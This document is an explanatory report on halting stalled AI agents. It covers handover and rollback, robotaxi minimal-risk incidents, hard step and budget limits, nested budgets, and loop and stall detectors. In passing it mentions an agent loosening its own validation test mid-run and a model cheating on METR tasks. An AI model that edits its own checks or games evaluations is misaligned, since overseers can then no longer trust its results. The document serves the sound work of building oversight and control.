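The remaining actions need a person's approval beforehand. That person should see the recipients and the text, and the approval should cover one exact action and expire after one use. If somebody gives a general approval to "send welcome emails", a stalled agent can send the same customer twenty of them. The agent also has to be in a safe state while it waits for the answer, which may take a whole weekend. Few actions should require approval, because a person who gets hundreds of requests a day will probably stop reading them.

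### Four responses to the stalled migration

When the migration stalls at record 6,200, one batch is still open. The harness could respond in four ways.

| Response | What it does | Suitable when | Wrong when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze | Blocks further actions and leaves everything in place | Nobody knows what state the data is in | The open batch locks a table that the live service needs |
| Roll back | Returns the new database to a checkpoint | Only the migration has used the new records | Customers or other programs have changed them since |
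| Finish the batch | Lets the current batch end, then halts | A limit interrupts work that was going well | The batch contains the record that causes the stall |
| Hand over | Gives a person the record and the decision | The next step needs judgement | Nobody will look within the holding time |

Freezing preserves the evidence and can't make the data worse, but it is the response most likely to cause problems over time, because the locks stay in place and the disk keeps filling.

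Somebody has to decide how far back a rollback should go. Returning to an empty database throws away 6,200 good records and leaves the conversion rule unchanged, so the next run will probably stall at the same place. Returning to record 6,200 is better if the validation test is sound. If the agent loosened the test during the run, some of the 6,200 may be bad, and the right checkpoint is the last one before that edit.

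Finishing the batch is the worst choice here, because the agent has been trying to do that for hours and record 6,201 will fail again. The harness would need a time limit on the attempt, and the same decision would remain when the limit ran out.

Handover is necessary because someone has to find out why the records fail. But handover alone leaves the engineer with a locked table and an agent that still has a working login.

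A combination works best for this stall. The harness blocks further tool calls and closes the agent's access. It copies the doubtful records and the open batch to a separate table for the engineer to study. It then rolls back the batch and deletes the doubtful records from the new database, but keeps the other 6,200 records. Finally, the harness cancels the leftover jobs, runs the five checks and hands over. If it can't tell which records are doubtful, it should only freeze and delete nothing, as long as the live service can run without the new table.

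### Minimal risk conditions in automated driving

Makers of self-driving cars have had to deal with this problem in public. SAE J3016, which defines terms for driving automation, uses "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach when it can't continue its trip. The term means a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be the lowest possible. Safety is also outside J3016's stated scope.

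On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The consultancy Exponent reconstructed the collision in an analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission. The car hit the woman at about 18.6 mph and stopped 1.78 seconds later with her underneath. It stood still for less than a tenth of a second before driving on to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

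The software had classified the impact as a side collision, after which it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane. After a frontal collision, it would have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software did not accept the position because of a map error. The dragging ended only because the wheels turned at different rates, which put the car into a degraded state and made it stop.

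Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In functional safety terms, the problem was a systematic fault, built into every copy of the software. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers all 950 copies and states that the car would have remained stationary with the corrected version.

So the car was better off stopped, but it moved to reach a position that its designers had defined as safer. Koopman argues that it should have waited briefly for remote staff, who connected within five seconds, by which time the car was already moving. He conjectures that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged designers to have the car move out of the way by itself.

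A harness that cleans up after a stall can also do harm, because it may have misclassified the doubtful records it deletes. It should verify the state before changing anything. If it can't, it should usually leave the state alone until the holding time runs out.

The handover after the crash also went badly. The first clips the car sent to remote staff showed the collision but not the dragging. Some of the remote staff had seen the car pulling over, yet Cruise's incident team first rated the event as minor. According to Koopman's timeline, an unambiguous message about the dragging didn't reach the company's crisis channel until 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. A handover record that ends at the moment of the stop has the same gap, because it omits what happened during the clean-up.

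Waymo's robotaxis had nearly the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut hit almost a third of San Francisco. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask remote staff for confirmation and wait for the reply. Waymo (2026) told the commission that from about 5 p.m. these requests far exceeded their usual number and replies slowed down. Some cars stood waiting at intersections, and Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

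Waymo counted 829 of its vehicles in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so fewer than 64 needed manual retrieval. The count includes stops in ordinary traffic jams, so it overstates the number of cars stuck at dark lights. All these figures come from Waymo, which also reports in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

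The harm to emergency services is harder to judge. In its filing, Waymo mentions two cases in which first responders moved a car by hand. Its representative had earlier told the commission that stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

Waiting for confirmation is sensible for one car at one dark light, but it depends on a quick reply. The power cut caused a common-cause failure, leaving hundreds of cars needing help at once. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which remote help depends on, although Waymo attributes the delays to the backlog. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings,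 a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argues that regulators should require backup remote operations for such failures. A post from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis blocked others, so clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent.

The same thing can happen to a company with 500 migrating agents. If a shared database fails, all 500 may halt correctly and hand over to the one engineer on call. At ten minutes each, the last agent waits 83 hours. The 40-hour holding time from the earlier example would be ample for a single agent, but about half of the 500 would exceed it while still in the queue. The response time in the formula therefore has to include the time spent in the queue when many agents halt at once. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests about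 dark signals, and a way to mark a whole region as blacked out so that its cars send fewer requests. The company could similarly replace 500 separate handovers with one message that the database is down.

### Systems that must keep working

In the cases so far, the agent could stop because something else kept the service running. Engineers call a system fail-safe if it responds to a fault by moving to a state in which it no longer has to work. For example, a train can usually brake and stand on the track. A fail-operational system has to keep working after a fault, perhaps with reduced performance, because stopping is dangerous. The standard example is the flight controls of an aircraft in flight.

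Many systems are somewhere in between. A car on a busy road has to keep steering until it finds a place to stop. Cruise's filing lists five degraded states for its cars, ordered by how much driving ability remains.

| State | Condition | Response |
|---|---|---|
| DS1 | Harmless malfunction | Continue for the rest of the shift |
| DS2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Complete the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
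| DS3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over at the side of the road |
| DS4 | Partial loss of the main driving function | Slow down gradually on the secondary system, away from intersections |
| DS5 | Total loss of the main driving function | Stop quickly in the lane |

A harness could use a similar scale, from finishing the current batch to cutting off all access. But the scale works only for malfunctions the system detects. The Cruise car was not in a degraded state before the collision, and it did not enter one when it misclassified the impact.

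The migration is fail-safe as long as customers use only the old database. Suppose the company switches over gradually, and half the customers now place orders in the new one. A job started by the agent copies changes between the two. If the harness kills that job along with everything else, the databases will no longer match, and the warehouse will ship from an outdated order list. The job has to keep running after the agent stops. Such processes need to be marked in the register, and someone other than the agent has to be responsible for them.

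An ambulance service cannot stop, but an agent that assigns ambulances to emergency calls can, if a simpler program or a human dispatcher takes over immediately. The fallback might send the nearest free ambulance to each call, which is worse than a good plan but much better than none. Participants in the seminar that Troubitsyna and colleagues describe saw conventional components as a way to gain confidence in a system that contains learned ones, but they warned that this gives up much of the learned component's ability to generalise. That loss is easier to accept in a fallback, which only has to work until somebody repairs or replaces the agent. The fallback still needs its own holding time, because the nearest-ambulance rule may be adequate for an hour but leave a whole district without cover by the end of the night.

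## Limits on steps, time and spending

A harness can halt the migrating agent after 500 steps, after eight hours or once it has spent $50. These are hard limits because they apply however the work is going and the agent can't waive them. Hard limits are crude, but no other stop condition guarantees that a run ends whatever the model does. A check for repeated calls never fires if the agent keeps trying something new, and a model may never report that it has finished.

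### Why the counter must reach zero

Suppose the harness sets a counter to 500, subtracts one before every step and doesn't start a step when the counter is at zero. The run then has at most 500 steps, because the counter is a whole number that never rises and never goes below zero. This limit doesn't depend on how the model behaves, so it holds however capable the model is, and even if it is broken or controlled by an attacker. Computer scientists call a quantity like this counter a ranking function, and they use such functions to prove that ordinary programs terminate.

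The counter has to fall by at least one each time, because a quantity that halves at every step gets smaller forever without reaching zero. The money left in a budget might not fall at all. If the agent uses a model on the company's own machines and the harness prices each call at $0, the agent can run indefinitely under a $50 limit. A spending limit therefore needs a step or time limit beside it.

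A harness can guarantee that an agent halts by enforcing a limit on steps, time or spending. This doesn't conflict with the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually halt, but the harness imposes the stop and doesn't have to predict whether the agent would stop by itself. However, a harness that stops an agent at step 500 can't determine whether the agent would have succeeded at step 510 or carried on forever, so some of the runs it halts will be false stops.

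### What the guarantee depends on

A step limit can stop a run only if each step ends. If a tool call waits forever for a database lock, the harness never reaches the next check. Timeouts on individual calls deal with this. OpenAI's *Running agents*, in its Agents SDK documentation, describes an optional tool timeout that raises an error when a call takes too long. A time limit on the whole run has the same weakness if the harness checks the time only between steps, so the deadline needs a separate timer that can interrupt a step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a defence against attacks that exhaust an agent's resources, has a token budget separate from its call limits, per-call timeouts and deadline for the whole run.

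A step limit also works only if every path through the agent's loop increments the counter. In LangGraph, a framework from LangChain, a developer builds an agent as a graph of nodes, and the framework counts rounds of the graph. If the code inside one node contains its own loop, it can call the model a thousand times in one round.

Finally, an agent's remaining allowance must not go back up. *Concordat* (2026), a software library for agents, lets an agent give part of its budget to another agent. Version 0.0.3 accepted negative amounts, so an agent that transferred minus 1,000 tokens gained 1,000. The next version fixed this. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes a less obvious case. If a message sent while the agent is working is still waiting when the run hits its turn limit, the harness starts a new turn for that message and restarts the count. An application that keeps sending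 messages, or a script that restarts every halted run, could keep the agent going indefinitely unless another limit applies.

### Limits on tokens and money

A step limit can be enforced exactly because every step counts as one, but the cost of a model call isn't known in advance. *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that token consumption is random and visible only after the call. A harness that checks its budget after each call can therefore overspend by the cost of one call, or of several if they run in parallel.

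*Bounded Autonomy* avoids this by calculating the most tokens each call could use before sending it, counting the full request and the longest answer the harness will allow. With 10,000 tokens left, the harness refuses a call whose request takes 7,000 and whose answer could take up to 4,000, even if the answer would have needed only 500.

In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) found that his default estimation method reserved four to six times the actual cost, so a run near its limit would stop with money left. Counting the tokens exactly brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added roughly one to two seconds per call. The guarantee also fails for some reasoning models, because providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap on the answer doesn't cover. For those models, Khan recommends using the provider's own controls as the main limit.

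### What frameworks do at the limit

Most agent frameworks offer some kind of hard limit, but they differ in what the caller gets back.

| Framework | What it limits | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Turns with tool calls | Returns a labelled error with the cost and a session ID, but no final text |
| Anthropic's Agent SDK | Spending in US dollars | Returns a labelled error, refuses new sub-agents and stops those in the background |
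| OpenAI's Agents SDK | Turns | Raises an exception, or returns an answer that the developer prepared |
| LangGraph | Rounds of the graph | Raises an error |

Both of Anthropic's limits are off by default, though Anthropic recommends setting a budget for agents in production. A low limit can cut a good run short. In the documentation's example of the failing tests in auth.ts, a limit of two turns would have stopped the agent after it read the files but before it edited anything.

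An exception raised when a run hits its limit can discard the record of the work. In *MaxTurnsExceeded error during agent tool execution*, a user of OpenAI's SDK reports being unable to retrieve either the final output or the last tool result after the run hit its limit. The forum user nirgi describes a similar problem with LangChain in *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*. These are single reports, but the information they describe losing is what an engineer needs for a handover. The harness should write its log outside the run, where an exception can't discard it.

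Both frameworks offer a workaround. LangChain's *How to return state before hitting recursion limit* describes a counter of remaining steps, which the graph can check so that it finishes and returns its state before reaching the limit. OpenAI lets the developer supply a function that returns a fallback answer, such as a sentence explaining that the agent ran out of turns. A program that reads only the final answer could treat this sentence as the result of the task, so the fallback should include an explicit status.

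The error doesn't show whether the agent was stuck. LangChain's *GRAPH_RECURSION_LIMIT* says that an endless cycle between two nodes is a common cause, but that complex graphs may reach the default limit naturally. It advises developers to look for a cycle if they expected few iterations, and to raise the limit if the graph is complex. Someone has to inspect the run before choosing, because raising the limit for a stalled agent only prolongs the stall.

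### Loops that no limit covers

A limit works only if the developer includes it and puts it in the right place. IAL-Scan, the tool Hou and colleagues used for the count of endless loops given earlier, looks for missing or misplaced limits. It searches for feedback paths, where the result of one action leads to the next round of actions. Hou and colleagues call a feedback path with no effective limit an infinite agentic loop.

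Such paths are hard to spot because much of the loop may be inside the framework. A developer may register a tool in one file and define the agent in another, and no line of the developer's own code says "repeat". IAL-Scan works as follows:

1. It translates code written for eight frameworks into a common list of facts, such as loops, model calls, additions to the message history, exits and limits.
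2. It joins these facts into a graph, including links that exist only through the framework, such as the return of a tool's result to the model.
3. It finds parts of the graph where execution can go round in a circle, and keeps those that can make costly calls or enlarge the stored state.
4. It checks what decides whether the loop continues, and whether a limit covers the whole path.
5. A language model filters out doubtful candidates, and people review the rest.

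The fourth step matters most. An exit that depends on the model's output does not count as a limit, nor does a turn limit on an inner agent if an outer loop can keep restarting it. IAL-Scan looks for an imposed limit and doesn't try to predict whether a given loop will end, so it doesn't have to solve the halting problem.

Hou and colleagues illustrate the fault with bisheng, an open-source project that contains a wrapper for models from the provider Moonshot. The wrapper calls the model and repeats the call as long as the response's finish reason is "tool_calls". When the model requests a web search, the wrapper adds the request and a tool message to the history and sends the longer history back. The code contains a break statement, but it exits only an inner loop over the requested tools, so the outer loop continues. Nothing in the wrapper ends the run until the model stops requesting tools.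 Limiting the number of rounds in the outer loop would fix this.

In the full test, the static stage found 340 candidates in 264 of the 6,549 repositories. The language model cut these to 74 reports, and the reviewers confirmed the 68 failures mentioned above (91.9% precision). In all six false alarms, the loop had an effective limit that IAL-Scan had failed to connect to it. One loop relied on a framework's default of three iterations. In 26 of the 68 failures, the model's output controlled whether the loop ended.

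Precision measures how many reports were right, not how many loops the analyser missed. Hou and colleagues looked for missed loops with two other methods based on language models, and confirmed seven. But they ran these methods only on the 264 projects where IAL-Scan had already found a candidate, so they didn't check the other 6,285 this way. The language model's filtering also varied between runs, and two repeats with the same settings covered 64 and 60 of the 68 failures. These repositories therefore probably contain more than 68 such loops.

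IAL-Scan handles only Python, and it has trouble with custom schedulers and with stopping rules that depend on outside systems or on the meaning of a text. It also cannot detect a stall that stays within a limit.

Khan collected 63 confirmed reports of overruns from the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects. The worst cost one user about $2,150. Retry loops were the largest group in his wider catalogue, with 27 of 110 entries, though a second rater agreed only moderately with how he grouped entries by cause. Khan chose the projects partly because they had such problems, so his figures show that overruns recur but not how common they are.

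### How nested limits multiply

Each limit in a system can look modest while the total is enormous. Suppose the migrating agent has a limit of 20 steps and can start five sub-agents in each. Every sub-agent also has a limit of 20 steps, and the harness tries each model call up to three times if it fails. The sub-agents can then make this many calls:

*20 steps × 5 sub-agents × 20 steps × 3 tries = 6,000 calls*

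The parent can make up to 60 more calls itself. If every sub-agent can also start five agents per step, the third level allows another 600,000 calls. The run still ends, but at ten cents a call it could cost more than $60,000.

The remedy is a budget for the whole tree of agents. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) gives a rule for dividing it:

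*the parent's own use + the sum of its children's budgets ≤ the parent's budget*

If the rule holds at every agent in the tree, total use can't exceed the budget at the top. The proof starts with the agents that have no children. Each stays within its own budget, so a parent and its children together stay within the parent's budget, and so on up to the top. Retries count against the same budget. With 1,000 calls for the whole migration, the parent could keep 60 for itself and give nine to each of its 100 sub-agents, for a total of 960.

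Splitting a call budget equally among sub-agents can be wasteful. One sub-agent may stop at nine calls when it needed 12, while another finishes after three. A common pool avoids this, but a stalled sub-agent can then drain it and halt the others. A reasonable compromise is to give each sub-agent its own limit within the common pool and return any unused calls to the pool.

Agents that run in parallel can also overspend a shared budget. Suppose 100 cents remain and two sub-agents each try to make a call that costs 80. If both read the counter before either subtracts its cost, both calls go ahead and the budget is overspent by 60 cents. When Khan tested this pattern, a counter without a lock allowed overspending in all 30 runs, while a properly locked one never did. For a single agent, a four-line counter worked as well as his far more elaborate Rust library.

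Crashes create a related problem. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) has each agent reserve the highest possible charge for an operation, under a unique ID, before it acts. If the connection then times out and the harness returns the money to the budget, but the provider completes the call anyway, the agent can spend the same money twice. Zhu and Wang's checks caught a deliberately faulty version that made such refunds. It's safer to keep the reservation until somebody knows whether the call took effect.

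A shared budget can limit harm as well as spending. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes ceilings on delegation depth and irreversible effects, among other things. The infrastructure sets these ceilings at the start, and they can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. In the migration, a ceiling of 10,000 welcome emails, one per customer, wouldn't prevent duplicates but would limit how many could be sent. A token budget limits duplicates only indirectly.

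### Choosing the number

A limit that suited last year's agent may halt this year's in the middle of useful work, because agents can now complete longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks this growth. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time.

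In January, METR (2026) estimated that this horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. Its previous set of tasks had given 109 days. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 17-fold at the first rate and about 10-fold at the second, so the choice of tasks alone makes a large difference. In March, after publishing these figures, METR also corrected a mistake in its calculations.

Estimates for individual models can be far less certain. METR's June report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gives three estimates, depending on how it treats runs in which the model cheated.

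| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR (2026) does not consider any of these a robust measurement. It also warns on its tracking page that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

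The company could not use even a precise horizon as a time limit, because a horizon measures a task's difficulty in human working time. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an 11-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent should get 11 hours. METR's tasks are also self-contained and mostly about software, whereas a real migration depends on old data and undocumented decisions. The trend is a good reason to review limits every few months, but the company has to base those limits on runs of the agent on its own tasks.

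For the migration, the engineer can base the step limit on the size of the job. There are 100 batches of 100 records, and each batch takes four steps (read, convert, write and validate), so a smooth run takes 400 steps. If the slowest successful trial took 460, a limit of 500 is reasonable. A migration of 50,000 records would need a limit of about 2,500.

The trials themselves need a much higher limit. If they also stopped at 500 steps, a run that would have succeeded at 700 would look like a failure, and the engineer would not learn that the limit was too low. METR has the same problem because it limits the tokens in each evaluation run, so it checks afterwards whether the model had enough. The engineer should repeat the trials after changing the model or tools.

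A hard limit also protects less against a stall when the task is longer. The migration stalls after 62 batches, at about step 248, and the limit leaves the agent roughly 250 more steps in which to rewrite records. With 50,000 records and a limit of 2,500 steps, a stall at the same record would leave the agent more than 2,200 steps.

A second counter, which works like the progress-based watchdog but counts steps, can shorten this. The harness could allow 12 steps per batch, three times the usual number, and reset the counter only when a batch passes validation for the first time. The run must still end, because the number of batches that have never passed can only fall. This counter alone would allow at most 100 × 12 = 1,200 steps, and the overall limit of 500 still applies. In the stalled migration, it would halt the agent at about step 260. Unlike the first counter, however, it works only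 if the harness can recognise progress.

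## Detecting a stall from actions and results

A harness can look for a stall in the log of tool calls and results or in the state of the databases and files. The harness already has the log, so a developer can add a detector that reads only the log to almost any agent. The state is better evidence of whether the work is advancing, but someone has to decide which parts of it indicate progress.

### Identical calls

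The simplest detector compares the name and arguments of each tool call with those of earlier calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) formally defines a loop as the same call made twice within a window of W calls. In the migration, this rule would halt healthy runs. Each batch takes four steps, so if every batch uses the same validation command, any window of four or more calls would flag the repeated command in the second batch.

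OpenRouter's *Doom-Loop Detection* describes a more forgiving version, which developers can switch on in OpenRouter's software for building agents. With the recommended settings, it logs a repeated call at a count of two, refuses to run it at three and ends the run at six. Several identical calls in one step count once, because the model hasn't yet received a result. Calls to other tools don't reset the count. As documented, it would soon refuse to rerun the same test command for an agent that is editing code, even if every edit had fixed something. The developer can prevent this by exempting the tool.

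The detector also misses a repeated call if any argument changes, such as a timestamp. The developer can tell it to ignore the timestamp, but has to know about the problem first.

Some detectors look for repetition in the model's text instead. *[Bug] False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, describes a detector that cut off an answer during a long run of zeros in a binary IPv6 address. A reply calls this a likely false positive.

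### Identical calls with identical results

Comparing results as well as calls solves the problem with the test command if the test output changes when the code improves. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) count a step as a loop if the agent repeats any earlier call with the same arguments and gets the same result. They tested this on CodeGym, a set of tasks that an agent solves through sequences of tool calls. Qwen3-8B, a small model, looped in 29.0% of runs when it could see its full history. When the harness summarised the history each time it passed 4,096 tokens, the model looped in 57.3% of runs.

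Missing records explain part of the increase. Chen and colleagues took 300 summarised histories and removed the latest call and its result from one copy of each. The model repeated that call in 48.8% of samples without the record and 3.3% with it. Changing how the harness shortens the context will therefore probably change how often the detector fires.

A single repeat is a poor reason to halt a run. With summarised histories, Qwen3-8B failed 85% of the runs that contained a loop and 68% of those that didn't. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, failed 48% of the runs with a loop and 12% of those without. If a harness had halted Gemini at the first repeat, 52% of the runs it stopped would otherwise have succeeded.

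The rule also misfires when results contain too little information. Suppose the migrating agent calls a tool named "convert next batch", which takes no arguments and always replies "done". A healthy run then consists of identical calls with identical results. The tool should return the batch number so that the results differ. If every reply includes the time of day, however, the rule will miss real stalls because no two results will match.

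### The OpenHands stuck detector

OpenHands, an open-source platform for coding agents, has a stall detector that is on by default. It checks the events since the user's last message for five patterns.

| Pattern | Threshold in the documentation | Example in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Same action, same result | 4 times | The agent reruns the validation test without changing anything |
| Same action, each time with an error | 3 times | The agent resends a malformed query |
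| Messages from the agent with no user input or meaningful progress | 3 in a row | The agent keeps announcing that it will check the surnames |
| Two action-and-result pairs that alternate | 6 cycles | The agent locks and unlocks the table |
| Repeated errors about the size of the context window | Not stated | The log no longer fits, and shortening it doesn't help |

The detector would miss the agent that keeps changing a column's type back and forth, with a test after each change, until the context window filled up. This agent never takes the same action twice in a row, so the first two patterns don't apply. It also sends no messages, and its cycle has four steps, not two.

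When the detector compares two actions, it ignores event IDs but includes the agent's "thought", the reasoning that the model writes alongside an action. If the detector works as documented, it would miss an agent that repeats a command but rewords its reasoning. This could be a large gap, since models often reword what they write.

The documentation's example also shows how a false stop can happen. The user asks the agent to run the same directory listing five times, and the detector flags the run after the fourth, even though the agent is only following instructions.

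### How often agents repeat a call

Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026), in *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents*, tested seven models on four tasks, with at most ten turns per run. They counted a run as livelock if it contained three or more identical calls in a row. Two tasks were dilemmas. In one, the user asked the agent to change a patient's place on a waiting list to save a child, and in the other, to inflate a company's profit to save jobs. The third task was a malicious request to delete a patient's record "just for fun", and the fourth was a legitimate request to calculate an average profit. The table covers runs in which the agent made a brief plan and then began calling tools.

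| Model | Dilemmas (2 runs) | Malicious request (1 run) | Legitimate request (1 run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-2.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 and Mistral-7B (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nine of the 28 runs (32%) ended in livelock. In one run of the legitimate task, the agent calculated the right average early, then reran the same code until it reached the turn limit. A check on the answer would have ended that run sooner than any loop detector.

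These rates are weak evidence about current agents. The models are old, and each model tried each task only once in this setting. Yu, Carroll and Bentley conclude that livelock is common in dilemmas and largely absent from simple tasks, but it occurred in 5 of 14 dilemma runs and 1 of 7 simple-task runs, which is a small sample. The count also leaves out every stall in which the agent varied its calls.

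### Cycles and unchanged states

To catch longer cycles, a detector can check whether the log ends with the same block of calls and results twice in a row. If it tries every block length from one to ten, it catches the column changes after eight steps, as long as the test returns the same messages each time. It misses the cycle if the second round contains even one extra step. It will also wrongly stop an agent that a user has asked to run the same three health checks every hour.

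A detector can also compare states instead of calls. It computes a hash, a short fingerprint, from the table definitions and customer records, and looks for the same hash earlier in the run. A match shows that the agent has returned to an earlier state, whatever commands it used. The engineer has to leave timestamps and log files out of the hash, or every state will look new. A match can be harmless if the agent is only backing out of a dead end.

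Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Going in Circles*, reduce this problem by checking the state and the action together. They had Jev play text-based games. Jev is a fast model that picks from a list of permitted actions without writing out any reasoning. Their program, LoopRoute, intervenes when Jev proposes an action it has already taken twice in the same observed state. A larger model then chooses up to two actions before Jev resumes.

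In the game MapReader, Jev on its own solved all 36 tasks in which it avoided such repetition, but only 3 of the 64 in which it didn't. Repetition predicted failure far more strongly here than for Gemini in CodeGym, so a threshold chosen for one agent may be wrong for another. Waiting for one more repeat before intervening lowered the success rate in all three games tested, though this test used only 20 tasks per game.

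A simpler rule halts the run if the state stays the same for several steps. *LocalLSTC* (2026), a control system for agents that operate graphical interfaces, reports a stall after three consecutive steps on the same subgoal with no visible change. It doesn't count steps that run shell commands, because their text output may show progress while the screen stays the same. Other agents need similar exceptions. For example, an agent that searches twenty source files for the code that shortens surnames may be about to find the fault, even though it changes nothing in the database. The rule can also miss a stall, because an agent that keeps adding logging tables changes the state at every step even if it gets no closer to the fault.

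### Blocking repeats does not restore progress

If a harness refuses repeated calls and lets the run continue, the agent can stop repeating itself and still be stuck. This happened in many runs when Yu, Ma and colleagues made Jev take its next-best action instead of repeating itself. Excess repeats in MapReader fell from 5,462 to 42, but the success rate rose only from 39% to 62%. With help from a larger model, it was at least 97%.

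Chen and colleagues found something similar with a program that blocked repeated calls and returned the earlier result. In 71.3% of tasks, Qwen3-8B still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. A harness that blocks repeats should therefore also count blocked attempts. OpenRouter warns that if the developer sets a threshold for blocking but none for stopping, a model can keep retrying the blocked call until some other limit ends the run.

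Telling the model that it is repeating itself sometimes stops the repetition. In *RADAgent* (2026), a system that runs software for analysing DNA sequences, the harness sent such a message 14 times and ended the loop in 12 cases. The other two loops continued until they reached the limit on calls. The 14 messages came from only six sessions, so the success rate is uncertain, but a warning has little downside if a hard limit will stop the run when the warning fails.

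### Smaller edits and drafts with the same meaning

An agent polishing a report may never return to an earlier version, but its changes usually get smaller. A detector can count the lines each edit changes and halt the run after several small edits in a row. This will sometimes halt useful work, since a one-character edit can fix a program. It will also miss an agent that rewrites everything each time, because a reworded paragraph counts as a large change.

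Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, compares the meaning of successive drafts. One model writes an answer to a question, a second criticises it, and the first revises. A small program turns each draft into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers designed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The first signal is the distance between the embeddings of consecutive drafts:

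*dₜ = 1 − cos(eₜ, eₜ₋₁)*

Here *eₜ* is the embedding of draft *t*. The distance is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction, and it can't exceed 2. The second signal is a quality score between 0 and 1 from a language model that acts as a judge. From the second draft on, the harness checks four conditions in this order and stops at the first that holds:

1. The critic has approved the draft.
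2. The distance has been below 0.06 for two rounds in a row.
3. The quality score is no higher than in the previous round.
4. The loop has reached its maximum of six rounds.

The two-round requirement in the second check is a patience window, which keeps one small revision from ending the run when the next might be larger.

Shrivastava proves that the loop always ends, using the same argument as for a step counter: the fourth check doesn't depend on either signal. An earlier version of the project also claimed to prove that the drafts converge on a single answer, but Shrivastava withdrew that claim and now measures convergence instead. On 60 test questions, the distance fell on average, but it fell in every round in only about 5% of runs.

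| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and maximum only | 3.92 | 38% fewer | −0.004 |
| All four checks | 2.40 | 129% more | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3 | 53% fewer | +0.001 |
| First draft only | 1 | 86% fewer | +0.030 |

The distance check cut token use by 38% with no detectable loss of quality, although the scores varied too much to rule out a loss of more than 0.02. The full version used fewer rounds but more than twice the tokens, because the judge scored every draft. The judge also saw the correct answer, which an agent in real use wouldn't have.

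A fixed limit of three rounds did at least as well as the distance check, and the first draft alone did better than either. Shrivastava points out that these questions have short answers that a single draft can often get right, so they are a poor test of whether revision helps. Picking the best draft of each run in hindsight would have raised the score by 0.115, but neither signal could identify that draft. The distance check detects when the text has stopped changing, which can happen even if the answer is wrong.

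### Waiting and rewriting

These detectors can flag an agent that is working correctly and miss one that is stuck. For example, one agent has started a 50-minute job that builds an index on the new customer table. It is right to wait, and it asks for the job's status every five minutes and receives the reply "running". Another agent has been stuck for hours trying to fix the conversion script. Each time, it sends a completely new version to a tool that runs the script and returns the result, and each version fails with a different message.

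| Detector | Agent waiting for the index | Agent rewriting the script |
|---|---|---|
| Identical calls | Halts it | Misses it |
| Identical calls and results | Halts it | Misses it |
| Unchanged state | Halts it | Misses it |
| Size or meaning of edits | Has no edits to compare | Misses it while the versions still differ |
| Number of validated records | Halts it if the timeout is under 50 minutes | Halts it |

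The count of validated records catches the second agent because it doesn't depend on how busy the agent is. But it too can halt the first agent, so the harness has to treat waiting separately. Microsoft makes the same point with an agent trying to buy concert tickets, which won't go on sale sooner if the agent keeps reloading the page.

OpenRouter's documentation shows how to exempt status checks from its detector. That prevents the false stop, but the detector then can't catch a wait that will never end. A user on Google's developer forum reports such a wait in *Bug: command_status permanently returns "RUNNING" for completed background commands*. The terminal showed that a command had finished, but the status tool kept returning "RUNNING", and the agent polled until the user cancelled.

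Waiting is safer as an explicit operation of the harness. The agent names the job and a deadline, perhaps two hours for the index. The harness pauses the stall timer, and ordinary code checks the job without calling the model. That code should query the database directly for the index, so that one faulty status tool can't prolong the wait. If the deadline passes, the harness halts the run or returns control to the agent with the timer running again. How often to check depends on the job, since frequent checks waste tokens and infrequent ones delay the result. Microsoft's *Tell me when* describes SentinelStep, which estimates a suitable interval from the task.

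### Choosing a progress measure

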